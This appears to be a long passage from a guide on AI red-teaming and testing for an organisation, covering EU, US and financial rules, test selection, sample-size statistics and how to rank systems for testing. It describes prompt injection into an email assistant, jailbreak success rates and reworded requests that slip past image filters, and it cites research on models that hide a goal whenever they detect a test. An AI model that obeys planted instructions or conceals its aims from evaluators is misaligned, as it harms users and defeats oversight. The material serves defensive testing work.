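One new EU rule depends on what a system can produce. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose, but providers can break it unintentionally if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

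This could affect the retailer's image generator before the high-risk rules apply. If the retailer builds the generator into its own advertising tool, it may count as the tool's provider, because the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. According to the regulation's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. The provider must also allow for people bypassing the safeguards without significant technical changes. No clause requires red-teaming, but it's hard to see how else the retailer could show that its filter copes with reworded requests.

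The ban still allows pictures of people in swimwear and virtual try-on tools, as long as they don't expose intimate parts. Since the rule on intimate images protects identifiable people, testers can use invented faces. Invented faces won't show whether the tool treats a celebrity's name differently, but testers can send prompts with celebrity names to the filter alone.

For child abuse material, the regulation's introduction mentions red-teaming as a legitimate activity that the ban shouldn't prevent. This exception applies only where national law already offers a defence.

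### Sector

US banks had guidance on checking their models long before chatbots. The best-known version was SR 11-7, from 2011. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

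The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, including traditional AI models, but excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC says this is because they are new and changing fast. A bank's general risk management should still cover them, but the guidance offers no specific advice on testing them. The regulators plan to request information on both, and *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned on 9 July.

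As a result, banks have detailed guidance on fraud detectors but almost none on chatbots that help customers move money. The regulators' caution is understandable, since advice written for today's agents could soon be out of date. But a bank that based its testing programme on SR 26-2 would leave out the systems that strangers can most easily manipulate through text.

Even for traditional models, the guidance describes validation, with no mention of attacks:

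- **Testing during development.** This may include out-of-sample tests, which use records kept out of the training data, and out-of-time tests, which use records from another period.
- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Monitoring.** Staff watch for drift as customers, products or markets change.

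An out-of-time test may show that fraud has changed since the bank trained its detector, but it can't show how fraudsters will adapt to that detector.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. Red teams need similar independence, and a bank could include adversarial testing in its effective challenge, though the regulators don't require it. SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

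Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team imitates real attackers against live systems that support critical functions. The law doesn't mention particular kinds of AI, but a test could cover a fraud detector or an AI agent if it supports a critical function.

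### NIST's overlays and ISO's red-teaming standard

NIST is one of the few bodies that plan separate security advice for each kind of AI. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as limiting access rights and keeping logs, and an overlay adapts them to one kind of technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, one each for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

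The project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term officially includes predictive maintenance models. NIST didn't change earlier documents, so anyone searching for the guidance may need to use both names.

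Only the predictive overlay has an outline, which dates from January 2026. NIST applies this overlay to both its examples, the maintenance model and the CV screener, whether the model runs on the organisation's own computers or in a supplier's cloud. The outline describes 11 controls in some detail and lists many more for possible inclusion, among them penetration testing by the organisation (CA-08) and by the developer (SA-11(05)).

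The proposal would add to existing requirements, because the outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate impact, which don't include penetration testing. But so far the proposal is only two entries in a list, without instructions for predictive AI. A penetration tester could break into the server that stores the CVs without ever submitting a misleading CV. To cover evasion, NIST would have to specify that the test includes attacks on the model's decisions.

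Some of the detailed controls come closer to that. One suggests testing whether an attacker can plant data that later helps them extract more of the training data. Under another, quality metrics can include resilience to known attacks, and organisations shouldn't deploy a model that misses its targets. The outline also recommends scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline.

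NIST had hoped to publish drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive overlay for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, but in early December its project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. It says organisations won't have to use the overlays.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also working on a standard for AI red-teaming, part 7 of their ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Buyers could cite the finished standard in contracts, but companies would have a legal duty to follow it only if a law or contract required it.

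### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who it applies to | Testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | In application |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Testing, plus resistance to listed attacks | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly providers of chatbots and generators | None, only disclosure and marking | In application |
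| AI Act, ban on abusive images | Providers, and deployers who make such images | No named test, but safeguards must work | In application from 2 December |
| California's frontier law | Large developers | Publication of their own approach | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Publication of their own approach | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US tests of hacking ability | Developers who volunteer | Tests of offensive ability | Voluntary |
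| US rules on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Testing before deployment | In force |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Operators in California and New York | None, only a crisis procedure and reminders | In force |
| China's rules on human-like services | Providers of those services | Security assessment, in the 2025 draft | In force |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly large US banks | Validation of traditional models | Guidance only |
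| EU financial resilience law | Selected financial companies | Red-teaming of critical functions | In force |
| NIST's overlays | Anyone who chooses to use them | Penetration testing proposed | Outline for predictive AI only |

### A hiring model, a customer chatbot and a frontier model

Suppose the retailer buys a model that ranks job applicants. This is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so from December 2027 the supplier will have to test the model and protect it against poisoning and evasion. If the model was on the market before that date, the duty may not apply until it has a major redesign. The retailer, as deployer, will have other duties, such as human oversight and monitoring.

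New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 40 of 200 women (20%) and 75 of 250 men (30%), the ratio of the two rates is 0.67. The law requires employers to publish this ratio but sets no minimum. The audit could reveal a harm that a security test would miss, but it can't show whether applicants can game the ranking. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists CV review as an example of predictive AI, so an employer that also wants a security test can at least use the January outline as a starting point.

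The retailer's customer chatbot faces much lighter rules. In the EU, customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. No AI rule requires anyone to test whether the chatbot states the returns policy correctly, and *Moffatt* makes a company in British Columbia liable for a wrong answer but doesn't specify how to prevent one. A companion chatbot for teenagers built on the same model would fall under the state laws in California and New York. The health charity's chatbot could count as a medical device if the charity intended it to recommend treatment for individual patients, and the high-risk rules for such products start in August 2028. A chatbot that gives general health information may fall outside those rules, even though a wrong answer could put someone in hospital.

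Developers of frontier models face the most direct requirements. The EU requires them to do adversarial testing, California requires them to publish their approach, and they can choose to join the voluntary US tests. These rules and tests apply whatever the model is for, but they are meant to find large-scale risks in the model, such as help with cyberattacks. They would not reveal that a retailer had given its assistant permission to forward invoices.

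### Systems with no specific testing duty

These testing requirements don't cover the email assistant, because the retailer didn't train its model, answering staff email isn't a high-risk use, and the retailer isn't a bank. If the assistant writes to outsiders, they may have to be told that it's an AI system, but telling them doesn't stop it from obeying a hidden instruction. The European Union's new regulation mentions agentic AI only in the list of specialities for outside assessors, under "emerging" technologies. Turning on automatic sending would make the assistant far more dangerous without changing its position under the AI Act.

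The requirements for high-risk systems don't cover the fraud detector either. Annex III includes models that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The exception applies even if the detector wrongly holds newcomers' payments six times as often as other customers'. Since July 2026, the amended AI Act has allowed companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to find serious bias in systems that aren't high-risk, but it doesn't require them to look for that bias. Companies must also keep the data from other parties, which would make it difficult to have an outside red team run the test.

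Other laws still apply, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to have a process for regularly testing the security of personal data where appropriate to the risk. The email assistant and the fraud detector both handle a lot of personal data. A company could reasonably test for indirect prompt injection as part of this process, but the regulation doesn't mention it, and a company that only scans its mail servers might believe it has done enough.

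Courts may eventually expect more. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports on a panel at the RSAC 2026 security conference, where the lawyer Scott Giordano said red-teaming was "rapidly becoming a legal standard". Another lawyer, David Patariu, thought companies should test for known problems, such as agents that delete email. The panel cited no ruling against a company for failing to red-team its AI, and several of the speakers work in security or advise on it. Still, *Moffatt* depended partly on whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and a company that has tested its chatbot has better evidence that it took such care.

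Kip Boyle, a security consultant on the panel, warned that the other side in a lawsuit might obtain a company's test records, and that a known flaw nobody fixed could be especially damaging. Patariu recommended getting legal advice before testing starts, because copying a lawyer into emails afterwards doesn't make the results confidential. The retailer should therefore decide who will fix the email assistant's flaws, and by when, before the red team starts recording them.

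## Choosing between red-teaming and other tests

Few laws specify a test, so the retailer must choose most of its tests itself. A risky system doesn't always need a red team. If a chemical plant's maintenance model misses a pump failure, someone could die, but few outsiders can tamper with the sensors the model relies on. The plant's operators mainly need to know how often the forecasts are wrong. They can find out by comparing old forecasts with what happened and inspecting the parts they replaced.

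Red-teaming is also unnecessary for a known flaw. If the email assistant loads images from outside addresses, an engineer can see how data might leak and should turn the feature off rather than wait two weeks for a red team to prove it.

Red-teaming is most useful when nobody can list the inputs that would cause harm and somebody is likely to look for them or come across them.

### Matching the question to the test

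Besides validation, penetration tests and benchmarks, the retailer can measure robustness by applying a fixed set of attacks, or changes up to a fixed size, and counting the failures. It can also run a bias audit, which compares results between groups of people, and monitor the live system after release. The table gives an example of what the retailer could learn about each system from each test.

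| Test | Fraud detector | Image generator | Customer chatbot | Email assistant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | Share of last month's fraud it caught | Whether pictures match the request | Whether answers match the returns policy | Whether summaries are accurate | People who adapt to beat the system |
| Robustness measurement | How far a thief can lower a score | How often reworded requests get past refusals | How often known jailbreaks work | How often known planted instructions work | Attacks outside the chosen set |
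| Bias audit | Whose honest payments it holds | Who appears in which job | Whether customers who write poor English get worse answers | Whose emails it treats as unimportant | Harm that affects every group equally |
| Penetration test | A way into the payment records | A stolen key to the model | Access to other customers' chats | Stolen mail credentials | Harmful output when nobody has broken in |
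| Benchmark | Accuracy on a public fraud dataset | Banned pictures from standard prompts | Harmful replies to standard prompts | Hijacking in a simulated office | The retailer's own data, instructions and permissions |
| Red-team exercise | New ways to make a stolen card look normal | New ways to get abusive pictures | Conversations that go wrong unexpectedly | New routes from a stranger's email to an action | How common each failure is in ordinary use |
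| Monitoring | A rise in disputed payments | Complaints about adverts | Complaints and repeated refusals | Messages to unusual addresses | Harm before the first alarm, or harm that nobody reports |

These tests often work best in sequence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes following red-teaming with field testing, which observes ordinary use. For example, a tester might discover that the chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline when a customer mentions a gift. The team could then write 100 questions about gifts to see how often the error occurs, and check the chat logs to see how many customers mention gifts.

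Red-teaming and penetration testing overlap when the system is an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a red team looks for harmful text from a language model but for harmful actions from an agent. It recommends checking the agent for undocumented tools and sending malformed commands to its tools. Penetration testers have long done similar things to ordinary software, so testing the email assistant requires people with both sets of skills.

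If the retailer uses only a red-teaming tool, it may in effect be running a benchmark. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 23 tools for AI red-teaming and evaluation. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, mainly run a fixed set of prompts, as a benchmark does, so they can miss problems that appear only over several turns or when an attacker adapts. More than half the tools used a generative model to score the answers, and their documentation didn't cover how reliable those scores were.

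CSET compares choosing a tool to choosing equipment for testing a bank vault. Lockpicks help a red team that is imitating burglars, but a team that plans to talk an employee into opening the vault needs personnel files. If the bank chooses the wrong equipment and the vault stays locked, the bank may become falsely confident in its security.

### Whether traditional systems need a red team

The argument for leaving fraud detectors and similar traditional models out of a red-team programme is that generative systems fail in open-ended ways that no metric covers, while traditional models already have validators. Teams seem to follow this view more than they argue for it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises current efforts for concentrating on generative models, and Microsoft's red team moved most of its attention to them after 2022.

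A bank could reasonably rely on validation for its traditional models and save its red team for chatbots. The best documentary support for this approach is the Federal Reserve's guidance SR 26-2, which leaves out generative AI, though the regulators haven't taken a position on red-teaming.

The claim about open-ended failures holds for outputs but not for inputs, which are open-ended for both systems. A fraud detector can make only two mistakes, passing a fraudulent payment or holding an honest one, and the retailer can count both, whereas nobody could list everything a chatbot might wrongly write. But a thief can try countless ways to make a purchase with a stolen card look normal, and only one has to work.

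Validators may also find the problem too late. Suppose the detector catches 950 of 1,000 frauds in March. In April, a gang discovers that late-night purchases of gift cards score low and makes 400 of them, on top of the usual 1,000 frauds. The detector catches 950 of the usual frauds and none of the gang's, so its success rate falls from 95% to 68%. Validators will see the drop only after cardholders have disputed the payments. A tester who posed as a thief in March might have found the gap first. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that substantial risk can remain after rigorous validation.

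The OWASP AI Exchange includes predictive AI in its guide to red-teaming, and NVIDIA's 2023 framework covers it too. The main argument for red-teaming predictive AI is that validators rarely act as attackers, and SR 26-2 doesn't call for it.

Not every model needs red-teaming. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only about a third of AI systems gave outsiders the access needed for black-box evasion. If a sales forecast uses data from the retailer's own tills and only managers see it, testers would have to assume an unlikely attacker.

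The wider view still seems better for deciding what the programme should cover. If an attacker persuades the chatbot to give a refund and then has to get the request past the fraud detector, a team that covered only generative AI could test only the first step. But most traditional models need only a light version of red-teaming. If someone can influence a model's input and would gain from a wrong output, the retailer can lend its validators a red-teamer for a few days. The validators know the features and the past fraud, and the red-teamer is used to looking for gaps. Otherwise, validation and monitoring should be enough, with a bias audit for any model that affects decisions about people.

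### Vague goals and a narrow focus on models

Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies offer it as the answer to every concern about safety. They mainly object that nobody has agreed what it involves. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify which harms it should find, who should take part or how to report the results.

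Testers found risky behaviour in all six exercises reviewed, and none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. A developer can reasonably release a model after fixing a flaw, so this alone doesn't show that the exercises were just for show. But developers often didn't explain their fixes, so outsiders couldn't judge them. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce.

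Red-teaming research also covers some kinds of risk more than others. Of 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and only 19 concentrated on risks that everyone would recognise as harmful, such as leaked private information. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly criticises red teams for concentrating on risks that are easy to measure, matter for compliance or have caused public controversy.

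But Feffer and colleagues also report that in every case red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but warns that red teams sometimes miss them. These findings are a good reason to keep red-teaming, but with clearer plans and reports.

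Practitioners have tried to make red-teaming less vague. The OWASP AI Exchange advises people testing agents to decide beforehand what they must cover, report how often each attack works, and list whatever they left untested. If the retailer's team tests its chatbot only in English, for example, the report should record that nobody tried French. Following this advice wouldn't make two exercises fully comparable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome considerably.

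Majumdar and colleagues object to the focus on models. They describe red-teaming as originally an exercise in critical thinking and want it to begin before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI. It would continue through design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. In a design meeting for the email assistant, someone could ask why it needs to send replies without approval. If there's no good reason, the retailer can drop the feature and will no longer need the most urgent test.

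Microsoft's review of 100 products partly answers this objection, since only about a quarter of them were models on their own. But most published examples still involve an existing product or model. Majumdar and colleagues don't test whether their approach finds more problems, and they acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. Their proposal is also so broad that all of risk management could count as red-teaming. It seems more practical to include a red-teamer in the design meeting and call that a design review rather than red-teaming.

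A limitation that matters more to developers is that red-team exercises usually stop once the model produces harmful content, so they don't show whether a user could do anything with that content (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). To find that out, researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without the model.

### How many clean attempts are enough

A team may attack a system many times and find nothing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that such a result has some value but does not prove the system is safe, and that testers can calculate which conclusions it supports.

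Suppose an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a tester needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which means:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| How often the attack works | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
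|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number is about three divided by the rate. This also works in reverse, so if the retailer sees no failures in 300 independent attempts, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

Repeated attempts also help attackers. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

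A system can therefore pass a test without a single failure and still pose a serious risk. An assistant with a 0.5% failure rate would get through 299 attempts without a failure about 22% of the time. If attackers then sent it 500 similar emails, it would follow the instructions in two or three of them on average. This matters far more if the assistant can send mail without approval.

Showing that a fix has reduced a failure rate takes many more attempts than showing that the rate is low. Kaur calculates that a team would need to run about 3,679 prompts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Fixing the permission that makes the failure harmful is often easier for a small team, because one check can then confirm that the software blocks the action.

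### Prompts that resemble each other

These numbers assume independent attempts, but testers often write one prompt and then produce many variations. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the next attempt adds little information. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. By this approximation, if the retailer writes 300 prompts as 12 groups of 25 and the correlation is 0.1, they give about as much information as 88 independent prompts.

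Testers also need to say what they counted. Anthropic reported 4 harmful results among 328 prompts for Claude 2, an older model, but it had collected five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't tell how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to a user who receives only one.

Testing with many prompts doesn't help if they differ too much from what the system will receive. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of the real queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble actual attacks, but passing them wouldn't show how the retailer's chatbot handles a confused customer.

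### Attackers who learn from each attempt

An adaptive attacker changes the next attempt after seeing the last one fail. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the chance of success can rise or fall as the attacker goes on. If pᵢ is the chance of success on attempt i after all the earlier ones have failed, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on each of the first 100 attempts, then works out how the email assistant treats quoted text and has a 3% chance on each of the next 100. The attacker will succeed at least once about 96% of the time. A tester who made 200 attempts with a 0.1% chance on each would find the flaw only 18% of the time.

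The browser-agent experiments by Chen and colleagues show that assuming a fixed success rate per attempt can predict the result of repeated attacks poorly. With a fixed 0.5% chance on every try, GPT-5.5 would have followed about 27% of the planted instructions within 63 revisions, but it followed 65%. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 2.1%, so the same calculation predicts about 74%, but it followed only 31%. The likely reason is that Sonnet 5 resisted some instructions however often the attacker revised them, so its repeated failures weren't independent. A team that wants to know how a system responds to adaptive attackers has to include them in its test.

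Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial. If an expert tries 100 prompts and changes each according to the last reply, all 100 make up a single trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start again without seeing the first person's notes.

One campaign can still provide good evidence if it succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one (90% compared with 10%). If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, it is only one and a half times as likely to fail against an acceptable system (15% compared with 10%). So if a team can get almost any chatbot to write something rude, its success or failure with a particular chatbot shows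 little about that chatbot's safety.

The retailer can estimate the rate for unsafe systems by giving testers a copy of the email assistant with a known flaw. If the testers miss the flaw, the retailer shouldn't put much trust in their clean report on the real assistant. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate, because the retailer would first have to know that a system is acceptable.

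### Classifiers that give the same answer every time

Unlike a chatbot, the fraud detector doesn't need repeated runs of the same attack. It gives identical payment details the same score until someone changes or retrains the model, so testing one payment 299 times provides no more information than testing it once.

The retailer can instead test 299 different fraudulent payments, chosen at random from past cases. If the detector holds all of them, the retailer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of payments like those. But a thief looks for the payments the detector misses and can keep using the same pattern once it works, so even a very small gap can be expensive if it's easy to find.

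Sometimes a calculation can replace sampling. For example, the calculation that a thief could lower the linear fraud score by at most 0.4 covers every permitted change to that payment. More complicated models rarely allow such a simple calculation, so testers usually have to search for the worst change and can't be sure they have found it.

A chatbot may combine deterministic parts with parts whose output varies between runs. If its safety filter is a deterministic classifier, a reworded message that passes once will pass every time, but the language model behind the filter may answer it on one run and refuse on the next. So testers should try each rewording once on the filter, then run the ones that pass several times on the whole chatbot.

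### Claims that behaviour alone can't prove

More red-teaming attempts can't settle some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests can measure a model's bias, put bounds on its robustness and show that it has a particular ability, but argue that these tests can't prove it has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever it recognises a test would produce the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

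Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, for example from a probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. But the researchers needed access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have. Seth and Sankarapu admit that these methods aren't mature enough to settle the question alone. A probe could measure the wrong thing even if its results are repeatable.

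Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections from people who favour existing methods, including the objection that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and statistical limits. They reply that the ways an aircraft or medical device can fail are better understood, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions it has to handle. Their reply seems right for claims about hidden objectives, but less important for ordinary faults such as a wrong refund deadline, which a company can sample and count.

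Another objection is that developers can restrict what a system can do, so that it stays safe even if the model has bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu consider this useful but think it only limits the damage and doesn't show what the model is like. For the retailer, limiting the damage is usually the more useful goal. If its mail software blocks every attachment to an outside address, testers can check that rule with a scripted hostile command, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model detected the test.

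## Ranking the systems and choosing which to test

Even after cheaper tests have taken care of some systems, an organisation will usually have more left than its red team has time for. It can choose among them in six steps:

1. Admit every system that a law, regulator or contract requires the organisation to red-team, and subtract the days for those tests from the total.
2. Remove every system whose main risk another test would measure better.
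3. Score the systems that remain.
4. Fill the remaining tester-days with the most valuable set of systems. (A tester-day is one person's work for one day.)
5. Record the reason for leaving out each of the others.
6. List the events that would reopen the decision.

Scoring comes third because it takes time and causes arguments, so there's little point in scoring a system that the team must test anyway or that the validators should handle.

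The online retailer might select only the image generator in the first step. No law requires the retailer to red-team it, but the EU's ban on abusive images makes it hard to justify leaving it untested. Two or three days of testing it with reworded requests might provide enough evidence, and the retailer can spend the remaining time on other systems.

A large company may not know which of its systems a law covers. Microsoft wrote screening questions and sent them to its engineering teams to find products that could fall under the AI Act's bans, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Experts followed up where an answer was unclear. Teams that build new systems now answer the same questions. A smaller company could do this with a one-page form.

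In the second step, the retailer's sales forecast goes to the validators. This step can also remove part of a system, such as the email assistant's loading of outside images, which an engineer can simply turn off.

### How Microsoft chooses

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from impact, so the retailer could ask the person responsible for each system to describe the worst result it could plausibly produce in use. The email assistant might send customers' invoices to a stranger, while the sales forecast might lead the retailer to order far more coats than it can sell. Starting from impact also makes testers less likely to pick the systems they already know how to break. But impact alone can't determine the ranking, because some terrible results are almost impossible for anyone to cause.

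By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media gives the breakdown as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. All of them were generative AI products, so we can't tell from this record how the team would weigh a chatbot against a fraud detector.

The central red team tests the systems and models with the highest risk, and product teams test their own with the central team's tools and guidance. The central team tests some models without ranking them first. Microsoft reports that in 2024 its team tested every Phi model the company released and every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. This makes sense for models that many customers build on, because one flaw can affect all of those customers. The retailer could also always test any model or filter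 that more than five of its applications share.

Microsoft sorts its other planned releases by having employees answer a small set of factual questions about each one, according to its 2026 report. Software then assigns the requirements for the release's level of risk. Factual questions suit people who aren't risk experts. An engineer can reliably say whether a product reads email from strangers, but two engineers who rate its risk from 1 to 5 may well disagree.

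Some cases also go to a programme for sensitive uses. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights

The programme received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, about a quarter of all its cases since 2019. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features. Microsoft's central evaluators may become involved when a case meets a criterion, but its red team will not necessarily do so.

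The red team concentrates on technologies that are both novel and high in impact. Novelty is a good reason to test a system, because nobody yet knows how a new kind of system fails, and the findings can help other teams. But a system can stay important long after it stops being new. If the retailer ranked its systems partly by novelty, the fraud detector might never rank high enough to be tested.

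### Tiers in finance

Financial regulators have published schemes that also cover traditional models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has proposed that financial institutions assess each use of AI by its impact, complexity and reliance. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary, impact means the consequences of a failure for the institution, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, its application and its data, and reliance depends on how much the system does alone and how closely people oversee it.

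ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial companies in Asia, objected to using complexity as a main factor in setting the category. It argued that risk comes from how a company uses AI, how much the company relies on it and what the impact could be. ASIFMA's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the objection has some merit. A simple logistic regression that rejects loan applicants can do more damage than a complex model that suggests titles for internal reports.

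The US bank guidance SR 26-2 uses complexity in a more limited way. The Federal Reserve counts it towards a model's inherent risk, along with the model's assumptions and the quality of its inputs. A separate judgement, materiality, combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the output. This division seems sensible for red-teaming too, because complexity makes a flaw more likely but is a poor guide to how much damage the flaw would do.

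MAS also worked with 24 financial institutions on a toolkit for managing the risks of traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Fintech News Singapore. The toolkit includes a handbook and case studies from the institutions. QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark* names HSBC, Citi and UBS as backers of the framework. MAS was still reviewing responses to its proposed guidelines when it released the toolkit, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*.

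A bank can use these schemes to decide how closely to manage a system, but it still has to decide whether to red-team it. Detailed public accounts of that decision come mostly from AI developers such as Microsoft, which have far more testers than a retailer or a regional bank.

### Scoring impact, exposure and authority

A company with hundreds of systems needs a quick way to find the few dozen worth a closer look. It can score each one on impact, exposure and authority to act. Exposure here means exposure to people who might cause harm, which differs from its meaning in the bank guidance. The inventory should already show who can supply inputs to each system and which actions the system can take.

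| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: the worst plausible result in normal use or misuse | Annoyance or a small refund | Lost money or leaked private data | Injury, sexual abuse, a lost job or a very large loss |
| Exposure: who can influence the input | A few employees | Most staff, or known business partners | Anyone |
| Authority: what happens before a person checks | The system displays text | It drafts or recommends an action | It acts |

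A workable rule is to keep any system that has either high impact or both high exposure and at least medium authority. The email assistant stays on the list even if it only drafts replies, because strangers can influence those drafts. The image generator stays because an employee could use it to make harmful pictures of a colleague. A chatbot that only answers questions about returns drops out of the full ranking and gets a short test instead.

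The categories need examples, or people will apply them differently. The possibility that a suicidal person might use the system is a central risk for a companion that teenagers talk to every day. It also exists for the returns chatbot, so someone could argue that every public chatbot has high impact. The company could settle this by writing down a few agreed cases and comparing new systems with them.

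Records of past incidents can help, but they have gaps. Microsoft reports that every event it classed as an incident in 2024 involved malicious use, and none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. This is some evidence for weighting exposure heavily. But a customer who believes a wrong answer about a refund may never report it, and even if they did, Microsoft's process would probably not class the complaint as an incident.

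### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

Scoring each column from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores can mislead, because the scores are ordinal. They show an order but not the distance between the steps. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose a chemical plant compares two systems. Its maintenance model scores 5 for impact, 1 for exposure and 3 for authority, and its document assistant scores 3, 3 and 2.

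| | Scale of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Scale of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance model | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 | 16 × 1 × 4 = 64 |
| Document assistant | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 |

Both scales put the five levels in the same order, but the document assistant ranks first on one and the maintenance model ranks first on the other. The information about the systems is the same in both cases, so the rankings differ only because the levels were given different numbers.

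Multiplying the scores also gives very different risks the same result. Three scores from 1 to 5 have 125 possible combinations but only 30 different products. If the top level for impact starts at $1 million, a system that could cause a $1.1 million loss gets the same 5 as one that could cause a $900 million loss.

The scores can overlap, too. A team may give an assistant a high impact score because it can send mail, then a high authority score for the same reason, so a single permission counts twice. A low score can also offset a high one. A model that could kill someone would get an exposure score of 1 if only employees supplied its data, and might then rank below a chatbot whose worst failure is swearing.

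Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria avoid this last fault because a system needs to meet only one of the three. Under SR 26-2, either exposure or purpose can likewise make a model highly material. The rule for the retailer works similarly. Such rules can shorten a long list, but they don't rank the remaining systems or show which ones can be tested in the available time. The organisation needs estimates in real units to do that.

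### Thirty tester-days and five systems

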